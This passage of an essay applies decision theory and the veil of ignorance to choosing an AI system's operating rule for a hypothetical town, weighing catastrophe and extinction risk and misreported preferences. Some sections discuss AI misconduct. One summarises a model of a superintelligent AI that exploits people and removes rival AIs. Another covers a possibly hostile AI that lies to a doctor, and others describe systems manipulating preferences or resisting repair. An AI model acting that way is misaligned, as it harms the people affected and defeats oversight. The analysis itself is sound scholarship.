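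But if a fair coin picks the colour, your chance of winning is exactly 50 per cent whatever the urn contains, and you prefer this plan to 40 points. Once the coin lands, you hold a bet on one colour, which you value at 30, so you would swap it for 40. You knew before the toss that you would want to abandon the plan. A town that judged rules by the worst possible share could have the same problem when it learned something new about its residents.

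The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson applied ambiguity aversion to choice behind the veil. He counts it as a form of risk aversion, so on Buchak's reasoning parties who choose for strangers should have it too. Chung reports that this leads to a kind of egalitarianism that Stefánsson calls distribution-sensitive utilitarianism. On this view, how much a life at a given level contributes can depend on how everyone else fares. Stefánsson suggests that if small changes in the set-up lead to such different principles, the veil may be unable to settle the debate between them, a conclusion that doesn't favour his own theory.

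Chung objects instead that Buchak, Stefánsson and most others treat the parties as one person choosing among lotteries and never explain where the prizes come from. The town's scores of 80 and 10 are open to the same objection, because nothing in the example explains how the system's decisions produce them.

### Parties who know their own attitude to risk

Suppose the veil hides each resident's group but not her attitude to risk. A resident with a *g* of 0.2 wants aggregation, one with a *g* of 2 wants the floor, and one with a *g* of 6 wants fixed principles. None of them is favouring her own group or making a mistake. Arrow grants Rawls's point that people with different utility functions will each maximise a different average.

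Nebel cites a result by the philosopher Simon Blessenohl that a society whose members use different risk functions cannot always choose rationally while respecting even the preferences that all of them share.

Rawls's veil also hides attitudes to risk. That removes the disagreement, but the theorist then has to give the parties an attitude to choose with. Buchak gives them the most cautious reasonable one. She notes that one could instead use the typical or median attitude in the actual society. Because people tend to give too much weight to small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes, using either of these would favour the very best-off as well as the very worst-off. A town that used one of them would build its residents' present attitudes to risk into its AI's operating rule.

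Another way is to let the parties keep their attitudes to risk and give each of them a veto. *On Measuring Welfare ‘Behind a Veil of Ignorance’* shows that if any member of society can block the acceptance of an income distribution, the society ranks distributions by their lowest income, as maximin does. If any member can instead block a rejection, the society ranks them by the geometric mean, which is the certainty equivalent at *g* = 1.

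If people's *g* ranges from 1 upwards without limit, and they are comparing a distribution with a fixed income for everyone, the most timid person accepts the distribution only if its lowest income is at least as high as the fixed one. Everyone can therefore agree to accept it only if it meets that condition. Everyone can agree to reject it only if the boldest person, with a *g* of 1, rejects it. In the town, requiring unanimous acceptance leads to fixed principles, and requiring unanimous rejection leads to aggregation with a floor, at 69.6. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether a proposed AI system needs everyone's consent to go ahead or everyone's opposition to be stopped.

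Attitudes to risk would not matter if one rule were better for everybody. In Chung's model of an economy, utilitarianism gives every member more well-being than Rawls's two principles do when people's productive abilities differ enough. The parties could then choose utilitarianism without deciding how cautious to be. In the town, no rule is better for everybody, because the majority does best under aggregation and the minority under fixed principles.

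The residents could still compromise on aggregation with a floor, which is every resident's first or second choice, whatever her *g*. In a vote between two rules at a time, it would lose only if more than half of the residents had a *g* below about 0.48 or more than half had one above about 4.2. Someone who cares only about the average would lose 2.4 points by accepting this rule instead of aggregation, while someone who cares only about the minimum would see the minimum fall from 55 to 40.

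## How the risk of catastrophe changes the choice

The town's scores describe a system that works roughly as its designers intended. They leave out catastrophe, in which nearly everyone, majority and minority alike, permanently loses nearly everything. Even a small chance of catastrophe can matter more than all the differences between the three operating rules.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A party behind the veil doesn't know which resident she will be or whether the system will end in catastrophe for all of them. Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption covers only the first uncertainty. His moral reason for it, giving everyone's interests equal weight, doesn't extend to possible futures, and the principle of indifference assigns probabilities that depend on how she lists them. Catastrophe gets a half if she lists only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but a third if she splits "no catastrophe"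 into "works well" and "works badly". So she needs either evidence about the chance of catastrophe or a way to choose without such evidence.

Suppose a catastrophe leaves every resident with a score of 1. Let aggregation carry an extra risk *p* of catastrophe and fixed principles none. To a risk-neutral party, aggregation is now worth

$$73(1-p) + 1 \times p = 73 - 72p,$$

while fixed principles are still worth 64. Fixed principles become the better of the two once *p* exceeds 9/72, or 12.5 per cent. With logarithmic utility (a risk aversion *g* of 1), the catastrophe has a utility of ln 1 = 0, aggregation is worth 4.174(1 − *p*) and fixed principles are worth 4.158. A risk of 0.4 per cent is then enough to change the choice.

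Aggregation with a floor also adds up preferences, so it may share the danger. The table gives the largest extra risk of catastrophe at which each rule still beats fixed principles.

| Attitude to risk | Aggregation | Aggregation with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0 | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Buchak's *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| *g* = 1 | 0.39% | 2.0% |
| *g* = 2 | None | 0.10% |
| *g* = 4 | None | About 1 in 10 million |

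("None" means that fixed principles are better even if the other rule is perfectly safe.)

This apparently strong case for fixed principles assumes that they are safe. Suppose instead that they carry the risk of catastrophe and aggregation doesn't. At *g* = 2, where a party strongly preferred fixed principles, a 0.57 per cent chance that they end in catastrophe makes her switch back to aggregation. At *g* = 5, where she narrowly prefers fixed principles to the floor, an extra risk of about 1 in 130 million makes her switch back to the floor. Caution pushes a party towards the rule with the less bad worst case. When the worst case is the same catastrophe under both rules, a very cautious party chooses almost entirely by which rule makes it less likely.

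Attitudes to risk matter so much here partly because the town gets only one try. It can average out lending mistakes over thousands of loans, but not a catastrophe. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a coin toss that pays ten dollars or nothing with a certain four dollars. If the offer comes once, two people may reasonably choose differently. If it is repeated many times, the coin toss almost certainly pays about five dollars a time on average, so nearly everybody would take it.

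The result also depends heavily on the catastrophe's score of 1, because for any *g* of 1 or more, utility falls without limit as the score approaches zero. At *g* = 2, the largest acceptable extra risk from the floor is 0.10 per cent. That figure would drop to 0.01 per cent if the catastrophe scored 0.1 and rise to 2.8 per cent if it scored 20. If the catastrophe scored 0, no extra risk would be acceptable.

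Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a reason to consider the higher score. He imagines an AI that is far stronger than people, cares nothing for their welfare, and wants what they produce. If it expects to go on taking from them, it gains by leaving them enough to keep producing, as a settled autocrat does. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape to a rival AI, and the AI has no interest in future output. But these conditions may well occur together, since an AI strong enough to ignore punishment may be strong enough to remove its rivals.

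### Which rule is more dangerous

Overriding a minority is a grave wrong, but it isn't a catastrophe in the sense used here unless it spreads. Crude aggregation could make it spread. For example, ten proposals might each take 50 points apiece from ten residents and give 1 point to each of the other 90. A system that only compares the number of winners and losers would accept all ten. If each proposal hit a different ten people, everyone would lose 50 points and gain 9.

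A system that adds up gains and losses rejects the first proposal, because the losses total 500 points and the gains total 90. But if the system underestimated each 50-point loss as less than 9 points, it would accept all ten proposals too.

The greater danger may be that a system that judges its success by how satisfied people are can do well by changing what they want instead of giving them what they want. This could happen without any deceit because, as Gabriel points out, people who have had hard lives learn to expect little. A system might ruin the town so gradually that satisfaction never fell. Harsanyi would have objected, since he didn't think every preference should count. But a designer would have to build that restriction into the system, and it is hard to say which influences on people's preferences are improper.

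Fixed principles avoid some of this, because a list can forbid manipulation. However, the list protects people only against the dangers its drafters thought of. It might ban lying but not flattery, or bar the system from hurting anyone directly but not from taking over the water supply. A principle can also do harm in circumstances nobody foresaw. If the town forbids its system to look at medical records without consent, the system may miss the start of an epidemic that it could have stopped.

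The worst case for fixed principles is a mistake that nobody can correct. Suppose the list contains an error that creates a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance over 50 years is 4.9 per cent, or 0.5 per cent if the town notices and repairs the error after five years. The same arithmetic applies to a mistake in how an aggregating system measures preferences, and such a system might count the majority's wish to keep it as a reason against repair.

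Both cases favour a rule that people can amend, but somebody could capture the amendment process. If capture led to catastrophe with a probability of 0.02 per cent a year, it would add about 1 percentage point to the risk over the 50 years. The amendable list would still be much safer than the permanent one, with a total risk of about 1.5 per cent against 4.9 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, the advantage would vanish. Amendment also helps only with errors that people notice in time to correct them. A party should therefore want the right to stop the system to be harder to remove than anything else in the rule.

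### When no rule is safe

Maximin cannot rank the rules if every one of them could lead to catastrophe, even though it seems suited to such risks. The worst outcome is then a score of 1 under all three rules, so they tie. A party could break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, which score 10, 40 and 55, and choose fixed principles, which have the 55. She would do so even if fixed principles had a 20 per cent chance of ending in extinction and aggregation had a one-in-a-million chance.

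Suppose the town could also do without the system, which would leave every resident at 30. Maximin then selects this option however small the risk from AI. But if living without the system carried even the slightest chance of catastrophe, perhaps from an epidemic or a neighbouring town's AI, the options would tie again. Maximin is therefore of little use to a real town, because its result depends on whether a risk is exactly zero.

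Rawls would not have used maximin here, because the cautious option does not guarantee a life the chooser can accept, which was one of his three conditions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner borrowed those conditions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) to say when people should guard against environmental harm without waiting for proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he added a fourth condition, that the feared outcomes be realistic. He thought the resulting principle fitted ordinary decisions such as buying insurance, and that disagreements about climate change were mostly about whether the conditions hold.

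Gardiner's condition that threats be realistic could break a tie between the town's rules if a party judged that catastrophe was realistic under one rule but not under another. She could make that judgment without assigning numbers, but she would still be using likelihoods, and maximin was supposed to apply because likelihoods were unavailable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and argues that no single principle captures people's intuitions about such cases. It recommends a collection of precautionary practices, taken from navigation, that cannot be ranked as stronger or weaker.

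Another rule for choosing without probabilities is minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what you got and the best you could have got in the same circumstances. Suppose that either aggregation or fixed principles might cause a catastrophe, or neither, and use the town's average scores:

| What turns out to be true | Aggregation | Fixed principles | Regret from aggregation | Regret from fixed principles |
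|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation is dangerous | 1 | 64 | 63 | 0 |
| Fixed principles are dangerous | 73 | 1 | 0 | 72 |
| Neither is dangerous | 73 | 64 | 0 | 9 |

Maximin ranks the two rules equally, but minimax regret selects aggregation, whose maximum regret is 63, compared with 72 for the other rule. Rather strangely, aggregation wins because its ordinary benefits are larger, so a party would regret missing them more if the other rule destroyed the town. The Encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson rejected minimax regret as a form of precaution because he thought being cautious means avoiding the worst case.

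In *Maximin* (2019), Sunstein calls maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general but allows it in four situations. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend eliminating it anyway, which is close to what Harsanyi said. The other two are when very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones and when nobody can assign probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to AI and concludes that governments may regulate against an existential threat before there is conclusive evidence of it. This is a reason to act early, but it doesn't determine which operating rule to require.

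### What a chance of extinction is worth

The economist Charles Jones has calculated how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his models, a planner adds up everybody's utility, as Harsanyi's observer does, and decides how much to use a powerful AI. The models compare using AI with not using it, so they don't directly compare operating rules.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones has to decide how bad death is. The town example settled this by assuming a score of 1. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and infers the utility of being alive from what people pay for safety. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 on standard figures, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. If risk aversion is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, a person who consumes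 *c* has a utility of 7 − 1/*c*. That is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however much the person consumes.

In his first model, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The planner should continue until a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption. This threshold is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With logarithmic utility, the planner reaches it after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner reaches it after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the threshold falls to 5, and the planner should never start because a year of life is initially worth 6 years' consumption.

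A second model has one risk, which everybody runs at the moment the AI is switched on. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. Jones finds the largest risk worth taking in several cases:

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
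| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Going from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk if people would otherwise stay at today's consumption for ever. But after Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is half of one seventh, or 7.1 per cent. Longer lives change the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does, because they are measured in the same units as the lives that extinction would end.

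A riskier operating rule that offers the town cheaper loans and shorter journeys soon loses its appeal to a cautious party, but she may reasonably accept much more danger for earlier diagnosis of cancer.

Jones also notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI, because extra consumption does more for them. Similarly, once the veil lifts in the town, the worse-off minority would accept more risk to improve their position. A minority member with a score of 10 under aggregation and a *g* of 1 would accept up to a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe to move to fixed principles and a score of 55. No member of the majority would accept any risk for the same move, since it would lower her score from 80 to 65.

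These results depend heavily on risk aversion. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) treat values from 0.7 to 2 as comfortably covering the reasonable estimates. They warn that in models of this kind one number has to represent several things, including prudence about extinction, patience and aversion to inequality between generations. Jones himself finds the results at 1 or below unappealing, since a planner with such a utility function would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

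People can also pay to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction over about ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million, the usual official figure, and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year until the danger passes. If the risk is half as large, the figure is 8.3 per cent.

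The numbers are large because, if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than national income per person (about $85,000). Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of national income to limit Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which the risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of national income, but in a third of the simulations it was nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. This means the town can partly control *p*. A party who prefers aggregation with a floor but fears its dangers can ask what it would cost to reduce them before she gives up the rule.

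### An AI that may be hostile

*p* might also be the chance that the system isn't following its rule at all. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a doctor who consults an AI without knowing whether its goal is to help or harm. The doctor knows what share of patients need a treatment and decides which other facts about them to reveal to the AI. The AI then reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment. It can lie, but its report has to agree with what the doctor already knows. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0.

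Suppose 30 per cent of patients need treatment, and the doctor reveals a trait that 30 per cent of them have. At best, the patients with the trait are exactly those who need treatment, and the payoff is 0.3. At worst, none of them need it but the AI gets the doctor to treat them all, and the payoff is −0.3. If only 10 per cent of patients have the trait, the payoff can only range from −0.1 to 0.1.

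The doctor in Fudenberg and Liang's example gives weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. Arrow and Hurwicz's axioms allowed such weighted averages, but here α can also be interpreted as the probability that the AI is hostile. The doctor should reveal the trait that 30 per cent have if α is below one half, and tell the AI nothing if α is above one half.

When needs are more evenly balanced, partial trust is sometimes best. If 40 per cent of patients need treatment, a hostile AI can do more damage, because it can claim that two thirds of the patients who don't need treatment do, and this fits the doctor's records perfectly. The doctor should trust the AI fully if α is below a third, and let it single out only about a fifth of the patients if α is between a third and a half.

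This reading of α is generous, as it pairs a friendly AI with the most informative facts and a hostile AI with the facts it can misuse most. The payoffs are also mild. If a wrong treatment did 99 times as much harm as a right one did good, the point at which the doctor should stop consulting the AI would fall from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. The practical idea still applies to the town. Besides choosing a rule, the residents can limit how many people the system can affect, which caps the damage if the rule fails.

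### Losses that strike everyone at once

Each resident faces a 1 per cent risk of death from a system that will certainly kill one of the town's 100 residents, chosen at random, and the same risk from a system that has a 1 per cent chance of killing them all. A party who considers only her own prospects has no reason to prefer one system to the other, whether she maximises expected utility or weights outcomes by rank. Jones acknowledges at the end of *The A.I. Dilemma* that his own planner has no reason to prefer one either. He adds that many people feel the two risks are different, which could mean accepting less risk than his models allow.

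Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that a wish to share risks fairly conflicts with a wish to avoid catastrophes. Suppose that under one plan Ann will die and Bob will live, while under another each has an independent 50 per cent chance of dying. The second plan gives a 25 per cent chance of no deaths, a 50 per cent chance of one and a 25 per cent chance of two. Someone may prefer it because it is fairer. If she judges plans by the number of deaths, she must then also prefer an even chance of no deaths or two to one certain death. A person who dreads catastrophes would prefer the one certain death. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982) found that most people given choices of this sort were averse to catastrophe.

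An egalitarian might even prefer the shared disaster, as she preferred the toss in which Ann and Bob did well or badly together. One way to express her view is to find, for each possible outcome, the equal score that would be as good as the actual spread of scores, and then average these equal scores across outcomes. The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed such measures in 2010. If residents score 70 when alive and 1 when dead, and *g* is 1, one certain death is worth 67.1 and a 1 per cent chance that everybody dies is worth 69.3. Anyone who finds this ranking absurd probably thinks that extinction is bad for reasons beyond the deaths of those alive at the time, such as the absence of later generations.

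### People not yet born

A rule that might lead to extinction affects how many people will exist. The parties must then decide whether people who may never exist are behind the veil of ignorance. A party can imagine being a member of a minority, but it is much less clear what it would mean to imagine being someone who never exists.

Suppose the town would have ten generations of 100 people without a catastrophe, and that any catastrophe would strike the first generation. Count a life that never begins as 0. If aggregation gives an extra 9 points per person in every generation, a risk-neutral party who adds up the points of all ten accepts a risk of up to 12.3 per cent. This is almost the same as when she considered only the living, because counting future people raises the possible gain and the possible loss in about the same proportion. If the town uses aggregation for one generation and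 fixed principles afterwards, the gain is only 900 points and a catastrophe loses 64,800, so the largest acceptable risk drops to 1.4 per cent. Counting future people therefore lowers the acceptable risk most when a dangerous rule offers only temporary gains.

Jones finds the same pattern. In his first model, the size of the population and the value of the future cancel out. When the gain is immediate infinite consumption, ordinary growth would eventually bring most of the benefit anyway, so the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner discounts the future less. Longer lives reverse this. With very little discounting and half the death rate, the planner accepts a one-time risk of more than 90 per cent. In a simpler version, where the same number of people are born every year and each lives twice as long, the planner accepts a 50 per cent risk of extinction. This follows from treating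 extra years for some people as full compensation for the possibility that the others never live, so someone who rejects that exchange will reject the result.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls's parties behind the veil all belong to one generation but don't know which, so they have a reason to make each generation save something for the next. Since they all exist, they have reason to avoid extinction only because they could die in it and because they care about their descendants. Applying maximin to every generation could even favor extinction. If the worst-off person in the town's history were going to be someone not yet born, a rule under which no more children were born would raise the minimum.

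In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak argues that policy should give the interests of people over the next 200 years or so about the same weight as those of people alive now, although she grants that this needs a fuller defence. Nobody knows future people's attitudes to risk, so her argument for caution on behalf of strangers applies to them too. She therefore supports costly measures against even a fairly small chance of climate disaster, while still giving some weight to their cost.

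### Whether anyone knows the odds

Unlike the choice Rawls described, AI catastrophe has published probability estimates. In his 2025 paper, Jones cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and the average was above 10 per cent. His own baseline for the next decade or so is 1 per cent, which he describes as relatively conservative, and one set of his simulations allows for risks up to 10 per cent. He wrote that the yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent in his earlier paper were "completely made up". Danial Lashkari, who discussed the 2025 paper at a conference, saw huge uncertainty about the underlying quantities but advised economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

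Estimates that put the risk of catastrophe at 1 to 10 per cent are better than complete ignorance, since anyone who trusts them can rule out both a negligible risk and a near certainty. But they aren't observed frequencies, because there is no record of many civilisations building advanced AI. *‘We simply do not know’* mentions that some people think AI is a case of ambiguity.

If a party is cautious because the odds are unknown, a better estimate could change her mind. Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that dislike of risk is a better basis for both Rawls's difference principle and precaution than dislike of unknown odds. On that view, a party has reason to be careful even if she knows the exact odds.

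The published estimates also concern the risk from AI as a whole, but the town needs to know how much more dangerous one operating rule is than another. Suppose the total risk is 5 per cent and choosing aggregation with a floor over fixed principles adds a tenth of that, half a percentage point. A party with a *g* of 1 would still choose aggregation with a floor, because she can accept up to 2.0 percentage points of added risk, but one with a *g* of 2 would choose fixed principles.

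If instead she thinks the extra half point is equally likely to belong to either rule, it cancels out for anyone who maximises expected utility, and she again chooses by the town's ordinary scores. So even a precise estimate of the total risk would not settle her choice. She would learn more from evidence about how each kind of rule fails and whether people can still stop the system when one does.

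## Why an expected-utility maximiser may also choose fixed rules

The town's scores of 73 for aggregation and 64 for fixed principles depend partly on how people behave under each rule. A resident who knows the system may cancel her loan or search her home whenever others would gain more will plan her life around that, and she may tell the system whatever gets her the best result. A party who maximises expected utility should count these effects, and aggregation may then no longer have the highest average.

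### Harsanyi's comparison of whole rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* places Harsanyi among the most prominent defenders of judging actions by rules and rules by their results. His *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985) defines the right action for an act utilitarian as the one with the highest expected social utility in the situation at hand. A rule utilitarian instead follows the correct rule, the one that would give the highest expected social utility if all morally motivated people followed it in similar situations. An AI system that follows aggregation decides as an act utilitarian does, while a party who ranks operating rules by their average results does what Harsanyi recommends.

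In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi uses a vote to explain the difference between act and rule utilitarianism. A thousand people strongly favour a measure, 800 oppose it and will vote, and voting is a minor nuisance. An act utilitarian takes everyone else's behaviour as given, so she votes only if she expects exactly 800 others on her side to vote, which would make her vote decisive. That is very unlikely, so most supporters stay at home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians must choose one strategy for all of them to follow. "Everybody votes" has a better outcome than "nobody votes", so they all vote and the measure passes.

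Harsanyi's requirement that everyone use the same strategy is an idealisation for people but literally true of copies of one AI system. Ten thousand copies of a lending program all treat the same kind of applicant the same way, so whoever writes the rule is choosing for every copy.

Harsanyi thought that what he called expectation and incentive effects were a greater advantage than coordination, and he illustrated them with promises. An act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever doing so brings even slightly more utility than keeping it. She can count the damage to people's trust, but only the damage from this one breach, which is usually tiny. A rule utilitarian asks what would happen if everyone knew that such breaches were allowed. Nobody could rely on a promise, and people would stop doing useful work for promised rewards. The best rule therefore requires people to keep their promises,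 with rare exceptions chosen by the same test.

Harsanyi extended this reasoning to rights, arguing that a society does better if people have rights and obligations that nobody may override for immediate social utility, except in rare emergencies. He conceded that, before rule utilitarianism, utilitarians had no convincing answer to the charge that their theory permitted any violation of rights that raised total utility.

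Harsanyi also thought that people value choosing for themselves. Many people might prefer a society with looser standards and somewhat less wealth and culture to one that regulated every minute for the general good. Harsanyi represents this by adding a procedural utility *V* for free choice to the value of an outcome. If the town's residents each valued being left alone by its system at more than 9 points, and only fixed principles left them alone, that value would outweigh the gap between 73 and 64.

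### Planning around the system

Harsanyi's argument about promises also applies to an AI system that allocates things people base long-term plans on. Suppose the town's system assigns business premises, and a resident is thinking of opening a bakery. Fitting out the premises would cost her 20 points, and running the bakery would be worth 50. There is a 70 per cent chance that someone else will then appear who could get 55 points from the fitted-out premises.

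A system that maximises the total case by case will give the premises to the newcomer, since 55 is more than 50. The resident can predict this. Her chance of keeping the bakery is 30 per cent, so she expects 0.3 × 50 − 20 = −5 points and never opens it. If the system never reallocated premises, she would open the bakery and gain 30 points, so the case-by-case system loses 30 points by pursuing gains of 5.

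A far-sighted system that intends to leave bakers alone has the same problem. Once the ovens are in, the 20 points are already spent, and reallocating to the newcomer gives a higher sum. Residents who know that the system maximises the sum will expect it to reallocate, so the system needs a way to bind itself.

An absolute ban on reallocation isn't the best rule either. If newcomers could take over the premises by paying the baker 50 points in compensation, she would be sure of her 30 and the newcomers would gain 5 points 70 per cent of the time, for an expected total of 33.5. Rule utilitarianism recommends the right that works best, which here is one that newcomers can override by compensating her. But setting the compensation requires knowing that the bakery is worth 50 to her, and she now has a reason to exaggerate and say 80.

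### Exaggerated claims

The accuracy of a sum of preferences depends on the accuracy of the reports that go into it. In the town, aggregation gives each majority member 15 points more than fixed principles do, and each minority member 45 points fewer. Suppose this difference comes from 15 decisions, each of which overrides a protection, gives one point to each of the 90 majority members and takes three from each of the 10 minority members. Each decision adds 90 points to the town's total and subtracts 30, so an aggregating system with accurate information makes all of them.

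Now suppose each majority member claims that every decision is worth a full point to them when it is really worth 0.2. They lose nothing by exaggerating. The system still makes all 15 decisions, but each now produces a gain of 18 points and a loss of 30.

| | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation, honest claims | 80 | 10 | 73 |
| Aggregation, majority claims five times the truth | 68 | 10 | 62.2 |
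| Fixed principles | 65 | 55 | 64 |

Fixed principles now have the higher average, so a party who cares only about the average chooses them. The two rules tie when the majority's claims are three times their true size. The minority could exaggerate in return, but the majority would still win, as in Feffer and colleagues' model. If everyone claims the maximum of 100 points, the majority's claims total 9,000 and the minority's total 1,000.

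Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, consider methods for choosing between two options that treat everybody alike and never give anyone a reason to misreport their preferences, whatever the others do. They prove that under any such method, the chance of choosing an option depends only on how many people prefer it. The method has to ignore how strongly people prefer an option, because if claiming a stronger preference could ever help, people would claim it.

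There are ways to avoid this result, but each has a drawback. A system can charge people for their claims. Ghoroghi mentions the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, which charge each person for the effect of her report on others, so that reporting truthfully is best for her. But payments favour the majority again if the town's minority is poorer. A system can also link many decisions. Schmitz and Tröger cite a proof by the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein that linking enough independent, identical decisions brings the outcome as close to the ideal as one likes.

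Rationing claims can help a permanent minority win the dispute that matters most to it. Suppose 90 residents form the majority and 10 the minority, and each resident has 100 tokens to spend across ten disputes. If the majority spread their tokens evenly, they put 900 on each dispute, so the minority can win one by putting all 1,000 of their tokens on it. The majority could still win that dispute if each of them moved two more tokens to it, and they would know which dispute to choose because a permanent minority's deepest concerns are well known.

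### Errors in honest reports

A system can also go wrong when nobody lies. Harsanyi wanted to add up people's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. He excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. A system observes clicks, answers and purchases rather than true preferences, and Harsanyi wrote that we often lack reliable information even about the preferences people show in their behaviour.

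His definition of a strategy has a consequence here. If an agent cannot tell two situations apart, its strategy has to prescribe the same action in both. Suppose a share *p* of the decisions that seem to cost each minority member 3 points really cost 40, because they lead to a wrongful eviction, and the system cannot tell which ones. An ordinary decision gains the town 60 points on balance and a bad one loses it 310. Making all of them is better than making none only if

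$$60(1-p) > 310\,p,$$

which means that *p* is below about 16 per cent. Beyond that point, a flat prohibition gives the higher average, even though five out of six of the decisions it blocks would have done good.

Errors also do more harm to a system that searches for the best option than to one that doesn't. For example, a system might consider ten proposals that would each lower the town's total by 10 points, using estimates that are equally likely to be 30 points too high or 30 points too low. The estimates are right on average, but about five proposals will look like gains of 20. The system will adopt those five, and the town will lose about 50 points. A careful designer would make the system discount its own estimates, but she would need to know how large its errors usually are.

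In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify a more basic error, in which people's answers concern something other than their welfare. If asked, most people will say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers may measure their enjoyment accurately, but it doesn't show whether such a model is acceptable once authors' claims are considered. Similarly, if most of the people who rate a system's outputs for harm don't notice insults to a particular group, the average rating won't reflect those insults.

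The paper therefore concludes that even someone who accepts Harsanyi's sum as the ideal may do better with other rules in practice. It recommends treating the answers as information about what matters and choosing the procedure that best serves the ideal given what the system can know. That procedure might give copyright holders a veto, or give more weight to the people a harm would affect directly, since they also tend to know more about it. In the town, it might involve asking the 10 what a search of their homes is like and giving little weight to the guesses of the other 90.

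Philosophers have long distinguished between a standard of rightness and a decision procedure. With this distinction, a utilitarian can support rules that never mention utility. But a utilitarian would support whichever rules work best, and adding up preferences may work best when they are easy to read and nobody gains by lying, as in setting the temperature of a shared office.

### The costs of deciding

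If a system cannot trust the strength of people's claims, it can still count how many people agree. Buchanan and Tullock asked how many people should have to agree before a group may act. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they divide the costs a person expects from collective decisions into two kinds.

External costs are those that other people's decisions impose on a person against her will. They are highest when any one member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town in which anyone may order road repairs at public expense. Each resident gets the whole benefit of repairing her own street but pays only a small part of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. These costs fall as more people have to agree, and they are zero under unanimity because nobody will consent to being harmed.

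Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise slowly at first as more people are required to agree, because a member who demands too much can be replaced. Near unanimity they rise steeply, because everyone's consent is essential and each person can hold out for the whole gain. The rational party chooses the rule with the lowest sum of the two costs.

A simple formula shows how the best rule varies. Let *x* be the share of the group that must agree, *S* the stakes, and *c* the difficulty of bargaining, and suppose the total cost is

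$$S(1-x) + \frac{c}{1-x}.$$

The first term is the external cost and the second is the decision cost. The total is lowest when 1 − *x* equals the square root of *c*/*S*. If the stakes *S* are 4 times *c*, the best rule requires half the group to agree. It requires three quarters at 16 times and nine tenths at 100 times.

The formula is invented, but its results agree with Buchanan and Tullock's conclusions. They expect people to want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away human or property rights, and they cite zoning rules that require nearly all the neighbours to consent before a plot's use can change. They see nothing special in a bare majority, remarking that 51 per cent of voters hardly seem preferable to 49 per cent. They also allow that a person may prefer to keep a matter out of collective decisions if she fears the group's decisions more than the problem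 they would solve.

A fixed principle in an AI's operating rule can give a person a veto on one matter while leaving others open to aggregation. For example, a rule that forbids the system to search a home without the resident's consent gives her a veto over the search. AI may also lower the cost *c* if a system can consult everybody in minutes. In the formula, cutting *c* to a quarter of its old value raises the share of people whose consent the best rule requires from one half to three quarters, so faster consultation is a reason to ask for wider consent. People could still hold out, though, and Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, doubts that the two kinds of cost can be added on a single scale.

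### When majority rule is best

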